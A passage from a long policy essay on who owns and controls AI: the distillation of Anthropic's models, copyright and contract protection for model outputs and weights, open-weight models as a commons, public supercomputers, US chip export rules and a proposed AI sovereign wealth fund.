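The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of a double standard. American critics had already made a similar point about AI companies. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) call it an "uncomfortable asymmetry" that developers freely use the world's data but restrict the use of their own models' output.

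The parallel is closest for the books that Anthropic bought. It paid for each copy, trained on it and, under Alsup's ruling, owed the author nothing more. Somebody presumably paid for many of Claude's answers too, since Anthropic noticed shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic also can't easily object to the competition, because Alsup told the authors that copyright does not protect them from competing works.

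Anthropic can answer that the distillers lied about who they were and broke an agreement, while someone who buys a secondhand novel makes no agreement. This is a real difference, though the argument is weaker coming from Anthropic, which downloaded seven million pirated books. It also applies only to how the distillers got the answers. If honest customers had posted the same answers online and Moonshot had collected them there, Anthropic would have no deception to complain about.

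Anthropic's other answer is that copied models are dangerous, because they are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons, and because authoritarian governments could use them for surveillance or cyberattacks. A novelist can't make that argument about copies of her book. But a model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer copied nothing. The White House treats copying and danger as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defends open-weight models while condemning distillation. Anthropic's argument about danger would count against both.

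It is hard to defend training on other people's writing without paying while banning others from training on Claude's. A developer could consistently let everyone train on any text they obtain lawfully, including its own model's answers, or it could pay authors for training on their work and charge distillers for training on its model's answers.

As CSET observes, the Chinese ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, yet also argues that the practice is widespread in both countries. According to Fortune, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need a false account to use it.

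### What the law protects

In its February statement, Anthropic announced better detection, stricter checks on some accounts and more sharing of information with other developers, but no lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley had found that no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, and they thought the companies had good reason to hesitate.

Copyright is a poor fit for a model's answers because American law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who writes a prompt to someone instructing a commissioned artist. The person chooses the subject, but the machine determines how it is expressed. Most developers disclaim ownership of the answers. Anthropic's terms give customers all the company's rights in them, "if any", provided that the customers comply with the terms.

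The weights have the same problem. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they don't choose the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning questions into answers. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled computer programs, which courts protect even though they are also long strings of numbers that nobody typed. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original version of the weights.

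A developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. Courts would probably find too little creativity in collecting everything available on the internet. The developer would also be arguing that its model contains the data, which is what authors claim when they sue AI developers.

Contracts are more promising, but they bind only the people who agree to them. American courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. The website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, although Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022 because copyright law overrode the site's terms. Courts that follow a 1996 ruling from Chicago would be more likely to enforce such terms. In 2024 Alsup rejected an attempt by the social media company X to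 stop the data company Bright Data from scraping X users' posts, writing that X wanted its own "private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to do worst in court, partly because judges are suspicious of contracts that forbid competition. Anthropic's case seems somewhat stronger than X's case against Bright Data, because Bright Data collected posts that anyone could read, while the distillers had to open accounts to get answers.

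Trade secret law protects the weights as long as they stay secret. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the law lets people take apart a product they have bought to see how it works, and it is unclear whether distillation counts as this.

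| What a rival does | Developer's main protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the file of weights | Trade secrecy | Ends when the weights become public |
| Trains on answers it paid for | Contract | Courts may not enforce a ban on competing |
| Trains on answers that customers posted online | Hardly any | The rival agreed to nothing |
| Breaks the license of an open-weight model | Contract, perhaps copyright | Copyright in weights is doubtful |

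Henderson and Lemley do not want courts to fill these gaps. They would rather have legislatures forbid harmful uses of AI than let companies create a kind of copyright through their terms of service.

### Do weights contain the works they learned from?

Whether a developer owns its weights is a separate question from whether the weights infringe someone else's copyright. The English High Court ruled on the second question in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the finished image generator was an infringing copy that had been imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that the weights were not one because they had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.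 She later allowed Getty to appeal.

A week after her ruling, a regional court in Munich decided against OpenAI. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs almost exactly. The court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them.

A calculation by Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, helps to explain how both courts could have a point. They treat training as a way of compressing data. The 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 take up at least 17 bits each, while the 70 billion weights of one version take up 16 bits each:

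training data: 15 trillion × 17 = 255 trillion bits

weights: 70 billion × 16 ≈ 1.1 trillion bits.

The weights are therefore about 230 times smaller than the data. No known method can compress ordinary text that much and recover all of it, so the weights cannot contain most of the text word for word, but they can contain some of it. Franceschelli and colleagues tested the model on the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each remaining word a probability above 0.9. Nobody could predict those words from their meanings alone, so the model must have memorized the sentence.

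They conclude that weights are either a copy of the training data or, more likely, a derivative work (a new work based on older ones). If so, developers might need the original writers' permission to sell a model's answers, even where the law allows the training itself. Developers of any model trained on those answers might need it too. On this view, Moonshot would owe part of any debt for distilling Claude to the novelists whose books Anthropic used.

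This seems to go too far. Although a model that has memorized nine songs contains copies of them, it does not follow that everything it writes is based on every text it was trained on. Franceschelli and colleagues are more helpful to developers when they discuss the European Union's special right protecting investment in databases, including those made without any creativity. They think this right could arguably cover a file of weights. The United States has no such right.

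### Owning an idea without taking it from anyone

The philosopher Adam Moore argues in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property* (1997) that people can own what they invent. Creating something gives its maker a weak claim to it, which becomes a full property right if it meets Moore's version of the Lockean proviso: taking possession must leave nobody worse off than they were immediately before. New ideas pass this test for the same reason as the drug in Nozick's example, so Anthropic takes nothing from Moonshot by refusing to let it use Claude.

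Edwin Hettinger, in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), asks why anyone should have an exclusive right to something that everybody could use at the same time. Private ownership of a field settles who decides when one neighbor wants wheat and another wants a football pitch. It also protects the crop, which a farmer wouldn't plant if he expected others to trample it. Nobody has to choose between uses of an idea in this way.

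Seana Shiffrin develops a similar objection within Locke's theory in *Lockean Arguments for Private Intellectual Property* (2001). Locke assumed that the world originally belonged to everyone in common, and on her reading he allowed private property only where people needed it to make proper use of a thing. An acorn meets this condition because only one person can eat it. Everyone can fully use a theorem or a melody at once, and sharing often makes it more useful, so Locke's usual reason for private ownership does not apply.

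Moore could reply that Moonshot has no complaint, since it is no worse off than before. But the complaint comes from Anthropic, which wants others to stop Moonshot from doing certain calculations on its own computers. Moore has to show that Anthropic's weak claim is strong enough to justify that restriction, not just that Moonshot would be no worse off under it. Anthropic does lose sales to a rival that distills its model, but hardly anyone thinks it owns its customers, and it would also lose sales to a rival that had invented everything itself.

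Hettinger also doubts that labor justifies owning the full value of an idea, because thinkers always build on their predecessors. Moonshot could use this argument against Anthropic, but it also applies to Moonshot, and more strongly if K3 draws heavily on Claude.

Hettinger's question and Shiffrin's reading of Locke count mainly against a right to control Claude's answers after Anthropic has sold them. Neither obviously requires Anthropic to hand over a file it has kept secret, because forcing someone to disclose something needs more justification than letting people use what they have already learned.

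### Who would pay for the next model?

Developers may still need some protection from copying to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $200 million a month after running costs, until a rival releases an equally good model and competition eliminates the profit. With a seven-month lead, the developer earns $1.4 billion, a profit of $400 million after training costs. If distillation shortens the lead to three months, the developer earns only $600 million, loses $400million overall and has no reason to train another model, which would leave distillers with nothing new to copy.

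The developer in this example needs five months without an equal rival, far less than the decades of protection that copyright would give it. Hettinger points out that intellectual property restricts the use of existing ideas to get more new ones, which makes sense only if the restriction is no greater than necessary. Users pay for the restriction while it lasts. At the prices Fortune gives, 100 million output tokens a month would cost $5,000 with Fable and $1,500 with Kimi K3, although part of the difference reflects quality.

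So far, distillation has not deterred investment in frontier models. From July to September 2026, Anthropic put almost $10 billion into compute and infrastructure, even though it had counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba with its models between May and July. It might have spent more without those exchanges, but the argument from incentives does not yet show that developers, who already have secrecy and a head start, need a new property right in their models' answers.

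If investment did stop, governments could pay for training and let everyone use the result. This would avoid high prices, but officials would have to choose which projects to fund.

### Published weights as a commons

Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to common ownership, although their licenses often contain restrictions. Meta required the name of any model built on Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3", and forbade various harmful uses. But if nobody holds a copyright in weights, such terms bind only the people who accepted them. Henderson and Lemley found that users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

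The same weakness affects licenses that require people to share whatever they build on an open work. Without copyright, little stops a company from improving an open model and keeping the result private. Cursor, an American company, used Kimi to help build the coding agent Composer 2. Keeping such improvements private is a mild form of enclosure, since the original model stays available to everyone else.

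Private companies supply most of this commons, and the strongest contributions now come from China. *Who Owns the Idea?* (2026), a personal essay, finds it ironic that some of the companies accused of taking Claude's abilities also give models away. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to PC Watch. But its developer, Moonshot, conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience" in an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. Epoch AI found a shorter lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026.

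Many American businesses depend on these models. Nearly 200 startups urged their government not to cut off access to them, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry. But a few companies with investors to satisfy decide whether to release new ones. One of them, Moonshot, raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion. If it stopped publishing its models, people outside the company could keep using K3 but would not get the next model.

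Publicly funded institutions have also published weights. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, which trained the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in 2025, along with its training method and documentation of its data. This is more than most companies disclose, and it lets outsiders check what went into the model. But the largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and neither project produced a model close to the frontier.

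### A release that nobody can reverse

A developer can decide to publish its secret weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. Meta discovered this in 2023, when unofficial copies of its first Llama model spread online. It sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. A California law on labeling AI-generated content requires developers to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels, but revoking the license does not delete model files from the customer's computer.

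Common ownership of weights therefore rules out joint ownership later. If a public body owned a frontier model and published it, the public would lose its veto over how people use the model, and no later vote could restore it. Gibbard's version of joint ownership allows a unanimous agreement to restrict the weights, but even that would work only if every holder of a copy kept to it.

A simple example shows when this is a reason to wait. Suppose that publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for two years. There is also a 5 percent chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, which would cause 2,000 units of harm once the weights were public. The expected value of publishing now is

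24 × 10 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 140.

If the developer first tests the model for six months, and the tests would reveal the danger in four cases out of five, the chance of publishing a dangerous model falls to 1 percent. The chance of publishing at all is 96 percent, and 18 months of benefits remain:

0.96 × 18 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 153.

Waiting is better only because the possible harm is so large. If the possible harm were 1,000 units, publishing now would be better, by 190 to 163. Waiting would also be pointless if the tests revealed nothing.

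The example assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If a rival will do so in four months, a veto over the first developer's release delays the danger by at most four months. Distillation could shorten the delay further. Anthropic warned that if distillers publish their models, dangerous abilities will spread "beyond any single government's control". The veto would have to cover every developer that can reach the same level, including by copying.

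Even then, people need expensive machines to run the weights. An analyst told MarketWatch that the racks needed to run Kimi K3 well cost $4 million to $6 million. Governments can no longer recall K3, but they can still influence who gets those racks, at least until chips become cheaper or someone distills K3 into a model small enough for a laptop.

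## Public supercomputers and chip controls: collective control of compute

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within four days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it was short of chips, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). K3's weights are non-rival, but computing capacity used for one subscriber is unavailable to others.

Compute resembles land more than any other part of AI does. The owner of a data center can lock the doors or close a customer's account, and inspectors can find the building and count the chips inside. The Lockean complaint that one holder leaves less for others therefore applies directly to chips. Suppose chip makers can supply 100 racks this year. Universities would have bought 25, but large developers order 90, which leaves 10.

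The comparison with land is weaker over several years, because high demand leads companies to make more chips. If the developers' orders pay for a factory that doubles output to 200 racks, the developers can take 170 and still leave the universities 30. The supply of electricity and suitable sites grows more slowly. The International Energy Agency, cited by Garrido-Merchán, estimates that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expects the share to reach about 3 percent by 2030. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, thinks AI's physical footprint is more like that of heavy industry than that of software. If a new data center takes all the spare capacity on the local grid, the owner of a factory that also needed power has much the same complaint as Cohen's B, who could no longer use the land that A had fenced off.

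The fishers and irrigators Ostrom studied had to agree on rules because they couldn't easily keep each other out, whereas a data center's owner can easily exclude others. Garrido-Merchán concludes that exclusion is the default for compute and that sharing has to be set up deliberately. To gain influence over compute, some governments have bought machines and shared them, while the United States has restricted what other owners may do with theirs.

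### Sharing public machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body founded in 2018, buys and runs supercomputers with national governments. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). A 2024 reform allowed it to buy machines designed for AI. The EU pays up to half the purchase price of these machines and up to half their running costs, as AIwire (2024) reported.

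Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers from universities, public authorities and companies in member states and associated countries can apply for the EU's share of computing time through public calls, and they pay nothing. According to Adra (2025), a European association for AI and robotics, experienced AI users who need a medium amount of time get it in the order they apply. Large AI projects apply by set deadlines, and a panel of experts chooses among them. Scientific AI projects can receive up to a quarter of EuroHPC's share.

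The most advanced of these machines will have up to 25,000 AI chips, according to a 2025 proposal before the Council of the EU. Suppose the EU controls half the time on one of them and gives a quarter of that to scientific AI projects. They would have the equivalent of

25,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3,125 chips.

If 50 projects share the chips equally, each has about 62 for the year. That is generous for a university laboratory but too few to train a frontier model. According to the proposal, even a whole machine is enough only for "middle-range" models.

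The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which started as a pilot in January 2024. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a mix of federal supercomputers, commercial cloud credits, datasets and trained models, allocated monthly. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

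In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the program, made it permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Alphabet up to $205 billion, as Fortune reported in October. Amazon's figure works out at

$220 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $25 million an hour,

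so Amazon spends as much as the center's whole five-year award in less than an hour and a half. This comparison is somewhat unfair to NAIRR, because the award pays for coordination and support and may not go toward buying machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The chips come from other federal budgets and from companies. EuroHPC does buy hardware. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, 25,000 chips cost $1 billion, which Amazon spends in about 40 hours. (Some of Amazon's money goes to things other than AI, such as warehouses.)

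Public machines of this size let academics do research they could not otherwise afford. They also slightly improve the public's position in any bargaining with developers, because the public has something to fall back on. But they give nobody a say over what OpenAI or Google trains. NAIRR also depends on gifts from some of the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset, and those companies could presumably stop giving.

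### Would Ostrom call them commons?

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share. The table applies four of them to the two programs.

| Feature | EuroHPC | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users in the EU and associated countries | US researchers and educators |
| Rules made by users | Governments, the Commission and private members sit on the board | Administrators decide; a user forum will give feedback |
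| Monitoring | Users report on what they did with their time | One national portal will handle access |
| Nested levels | National centers under a European board | One center coordinates many providers and works with regional hubs |

Both programs do well except on the second feature. Garrido-Merchán, writing in June 2026, found them strong on monitoring and nested organization, but noted that officials decide who is eligible and how much time each user gets. He classifies NAIRR as a "quasi-commons". The operations center has since promised a user forum, but this will change little because its members can complain about a rule but cannot vote to replace it.

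Ostrom valued rules made by users partly because users know things that officials don't. A researcher whose training run crashes shortly before the end needs a few more days on the machine immediately, and a panel that meets on fixed dates cannot grant them in time. A committee of researchers would probably have anticipated this and kept some time in reserve.

Still, there is a good reason not to hand public supercomputers over to their users. Another of Ostrom's eight features is that what people take matches what they contribute. In the irrigation systems she studied, the farmers who took the water also dug out the canals. EuroHPC's users contribute very little, and taxpayers bear the cost. According to EuroHPC JU, users usually have to credit EuroHPC in their publications, help publicize the work and submit a final report. If current users made all the rules, they could also vote to keep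 newcomers out. A few elected seats for users on EuroHPC's board would bring in their knowledge and leave the people who pay in charge.

European governments get a say in return for their money. For the larger "gigafactories" it plans, EuroHPC JU says the host country must commit funds before the call opens, and the Governing Board must then approve the location.

A more serious weakness is that public control can end once training is finished. The usual conditions do not require users to publish the weights, so a start-up may be able to train a model on free public chips and then keep it secret. Garrido-Merchán warns that such pooled compute redistributes effort but not power. EuroHPC could fix this by offering free time only to users who agree to publish their weights and charging everyone else. Some companies would then go elsewhere, but the public would lose little, since those companies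 were not going to share their models anyway.

### Forbidding the use of other people's chips

The US government has far more influence over frontier training through export controls than through the chips it owns. It bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any other country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by others. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a July statement by Kratsios that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

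A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to later changes of use, so a data center can't buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later without a license. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days.

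Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get a chip's score, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units.

The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

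or about 3 percent of one of Europe's largest AI machines. Operators cannot get around it by splitting the chips between several buildings, because data centers that share work over a network count as one.

Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that the chips will end up with someone other than the buyer. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

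The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The US government did not own Moonshot, the data center or the model that Moonshot might have trained there. In terms of Honoré's bundle, the data center's owner kept title to its chips but lost part of the right to decide who may use them.

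The same rule formally abolished most of an earlier system of export controls, including a category for AI model weights. The United States has thus given up a control on weights, which are files anyone can copy, while tightening its control on computing hardware.

Chinese developers can get around this veto by using Chinese chips or by breaking the rules, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. They may also get permission. Since January 2026, officials have considered sales of some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case rather than refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The seller has to certify, among other things, that enough supply remains for customers in the United States.

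### Whose veto is it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the November rule but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. BIS (2026) calls the chips "super intelligence" technology, using the administration's name for AI.

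Congress had little to do with the rule. The House had passed a bill to cover remote access, but the administration acted before it became law. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect. Officials can also use the veto for other purposes. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing.

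The chip controls are collective only in that a government decides on behalf of its own people. American voters can replace the officials who exercise this veto, but Moonshot's engineers and the Indonesians who lost a customer can't. Governments that had no part in the decision must also help enforce it, because the United States may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion, or add new licensing rules. Under Cohen's joint ownership, by contrast, everyone has a veto, and the United States would also need China's permission to train a model.

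A follower of Nozick couldn't defend American chip export controls by appealing to an owner's right to refuse a sale, because the government doesn't own the chips. A gunsmith may refuse to sell his guns to a customer he distrusts, but the government is stopping a sale that both Nvidia and an Indonesian company want. The follower of Nozick would have to show that the sale exposes others to a serious risk.

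The bureau does cite a risk, that sensitive technology will be used against American national security. But the controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on what it wants to train, so a careful Chinese laboratory needs a license where a reckless American one does not. This makes sense if the danger is that China's government will gain a military advantage, but much less sense if the danger is a model that anyone could misuse or that nobody can control. A veto against the latter danger would have to cover American developers too, and other countries exposed to it would have a claim to share in the decision, as they might under the treaties to cap compute discussed later.

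### Does efficient training weaken the controls?

Chip controls become less effective if developers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient every year. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods had been the main source of recent gains in capability. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less compute than outsiders had assumed.

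How far would a Chinese developer get with 760 H100s, the most it could rent from one data center without triggering the license requirement? In practice a chip manages perhaps 40 percent of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 330 million seconds,

which is more than ten years. With methods six times as efficient, a developer could reach the same capability in about 21 months. After another year of progress at that rate, it would need only three and a half months. To keep the rule equally strict, the United States would have to lower the threshold from 760 chips to about 21 within two years, and it would then be policing clusters that many university departments could afford.

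Efficient training methods undermine chip controls less when the aim is to keep American companies ahead, because a company with fifty times as many chips can use the same methods to train a better model. The controls only buy time when the aim is to prevent certain actors from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

Developers also need chips to discover better methods. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for work other than final training runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer short of chips cannot run as many experiments, although it can copy whatever others publish or fail to keep secret.

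If Kratsios is right that Moonshot had the best chips, Kimi K3 shows that the old rules had gaps, and it doesn't prove that a company can nearly match the frontier without those chips. Moonshot also expects slower releases without overseas computing, which suggests that access matters.

Even a developer that can train cheaply needs chips to serve its customers. Each newer chip counts as several times as many units as an H100, so the threshold allows only a few of the 72-chip racks described earlier. Each rack could serve fewer than 300 people at once on long tasks. A Chinese company would struggle to run a worldwide business on so few racks, but it could publish its model's weights and let others run the model. The November rule restricts computing for Chinese companies but does not cover Chinese models, so an American company may download K3 and serve it from as many Nvidia chips as it can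 buy.

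## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act and other plans for a public share

Export controls give the US government a say over chips it doesn't own, but no share of the profits companies make with them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed to give the public both a say and a share of the profits by transferring half the stock of every large AI company to a sovereign wealth fund. Schena (2026) describes such a fund as a government-run fund that invests surplus revenue for the long term. Sanders argued mainly that the public has a collective claim on training data, because AI is built on knowledge everyone helped to create.

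### How the tax would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would owe a one-time tax, payable only in its own newly issued shares. The payment would have to leave the Treasury with half of all the company's shares. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to give the Treasury 100 new ones, rather than 50, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?* The existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares but own only half the company.

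The Fund's stake would not shrink when the company later issued more shares, because the company would owe the Fund one new share for every share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee. Shareholders could not vote against this, because the bill overrides limits that a company's charter sets on new shares.

The tax would reach well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. It would cover businesses related to AI data centers, the hardware in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia would presumably owe half its stock because it makes chips. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold every year as methods improve. The threshold for chip exports needs the same kind of adjustment.

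Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, though large corporate splits usually take a year or more. Amazon, for instance, would have to separate its AI data centers from its online shop. After the split, the AI company could not own shares in any other kind of business, and no entity in another business could hold the AI company, so Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "held", so on a literal reading a pension fund might have to sell its AI shares too.

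### What a $7 trillion fund could pay

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises that an annual payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right:

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 343 million people ≈ $1,020.

But Congress would have to appropriate this money each year before anyone received it, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of sending checks. The amount would also vary. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

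A harder problem is that the Fund would own shares rather than cash. Private shareholders receive the same dividend per share as the Fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the Fund to collect $350 billion. They are unlikely to do that while spending so heavily on data centers.

The commission that manages the Fund could instead sell shares, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining holdings each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after ten, assuming that the companies issued no new shares. Selling stock to pay for the checks would therefore leave the Fund with less than half the votes.

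The $7 trillion estimate uses June 2026 stock prices. Prices might fall if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit, and a fall of one-third would reduce the payment to about $680. The public would bear half of any losses, though on shares it had received for free. Sanders's office is therefore not quite accurate when it states that the companies would bear any losses and the federal government would not.

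### What half the votes can do

Sanders's office expects the commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Blocking is easier, because an ordinary shareholder resolution needs more than half of the votes cast. If the Fund's 100 shares are voted one way and the 100 private shares the other, the resolution fails. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, mergers and charter changes generally need a majority of all existing shares, so the Fund could always block them but would need some private shareholders' votes to approve them.

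In practice many small shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 10 private shares ignore the meeting and the other 90 vote against the Fund, the Fund wins an ordinary resolution with

100 ÷ 190 ≈ 52.6 percent.

Directors usually need only more votes than the rival candidates, so the Fund might elect the whole board of a company where many shareholders don't vote. At a company with a few large owners who always vote, the election would deadlock, and the sitting directors would normally stay in office. If a company underpaid the tax, the penalty would raise the Fund's stake to at least 60 percent, enough to outvote the other owners.

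Managers decide on training runs and releases under the board's supervision, without a shareholder vote. Suppose the Fund's representatives hold half the seats on a board and consider a new model dangerous. Their motion to stop the release ties and fails, so the managers release the model. Cohen's rule for the field required both owners to agree before anything happened, whereas work in an AI company continues unless a majority of the board stops it. The representatives could change this by requiring board approval for every release, but they would need one more vote to pass that rule.

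Seven commissioners would control the Fund's votes. The president would choose four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the Speaker of the House's lists, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Five seats would be for particular kinds of people, such as labor representatives and AI experts. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Each commissioner would serve a five-year term, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

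The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so four commissioners could justify almost any vote. Their representatives on company boards could put the goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

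Cohen warned that a veto may not work in practice. The bill tries to keep the commission independent by barring anyone who worked for an AI company in the previous two years from serving on it, and by barring commissioners from working for one for five years after they leave. But these rules exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. The bill also ties staff pay to a federal scale with a maximum below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn. Board seats would partly make up for this by giving the public's representatives inside information.

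### Anthropic's special share

At Anthropic, a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, as Fortune reported in October. The Sanders bill requires each company to pay the tax in proportion to every class of its stock, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second founders' share and give it to the Fund. Two shares cannot each carry 50.1 percent of the vote. If that percentage belongs to the class as a whole, the Fund gets half of it and half of the ordinary votes:

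50.1 ÷ 2 + 49.9 ÷ 2 = 50 percent.

The founders would then lose their majority. But if Anthropic's charter gives the 50.1 percent to the founders' company by name, the second share might carry no votes. The Fund would then have half of 49.9 percent, or just under 25 percent, of the votes and couldn't block anything by itself. The bill overrides charter rules about issuing shares, but does not expressly override rules about how shares vote. Congress could fix this by requiring that the Fund hold half the votes as well as half of each class of stock.

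### Voluntary stakes and nationalization

Some AI companies had already offered the public a smaller share. OpenAI's April 2026 policy proposal included a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly, according to Fortune (2026). Industry sources expected companies to donate 1 to 5 percent of their stock. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting 5 percent from each leading developer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the developers want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

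President Trump likes the idea of a government stake in A.I. companies but has not committed to one. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said on June 5 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no fund had resulted, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). When TIME asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

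Trump has discussed voluntary stakes, but companies may find it hard to refuse. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* reports that his administration would not allow the foreign takeover of U.S. Steel unless the government received a stake.

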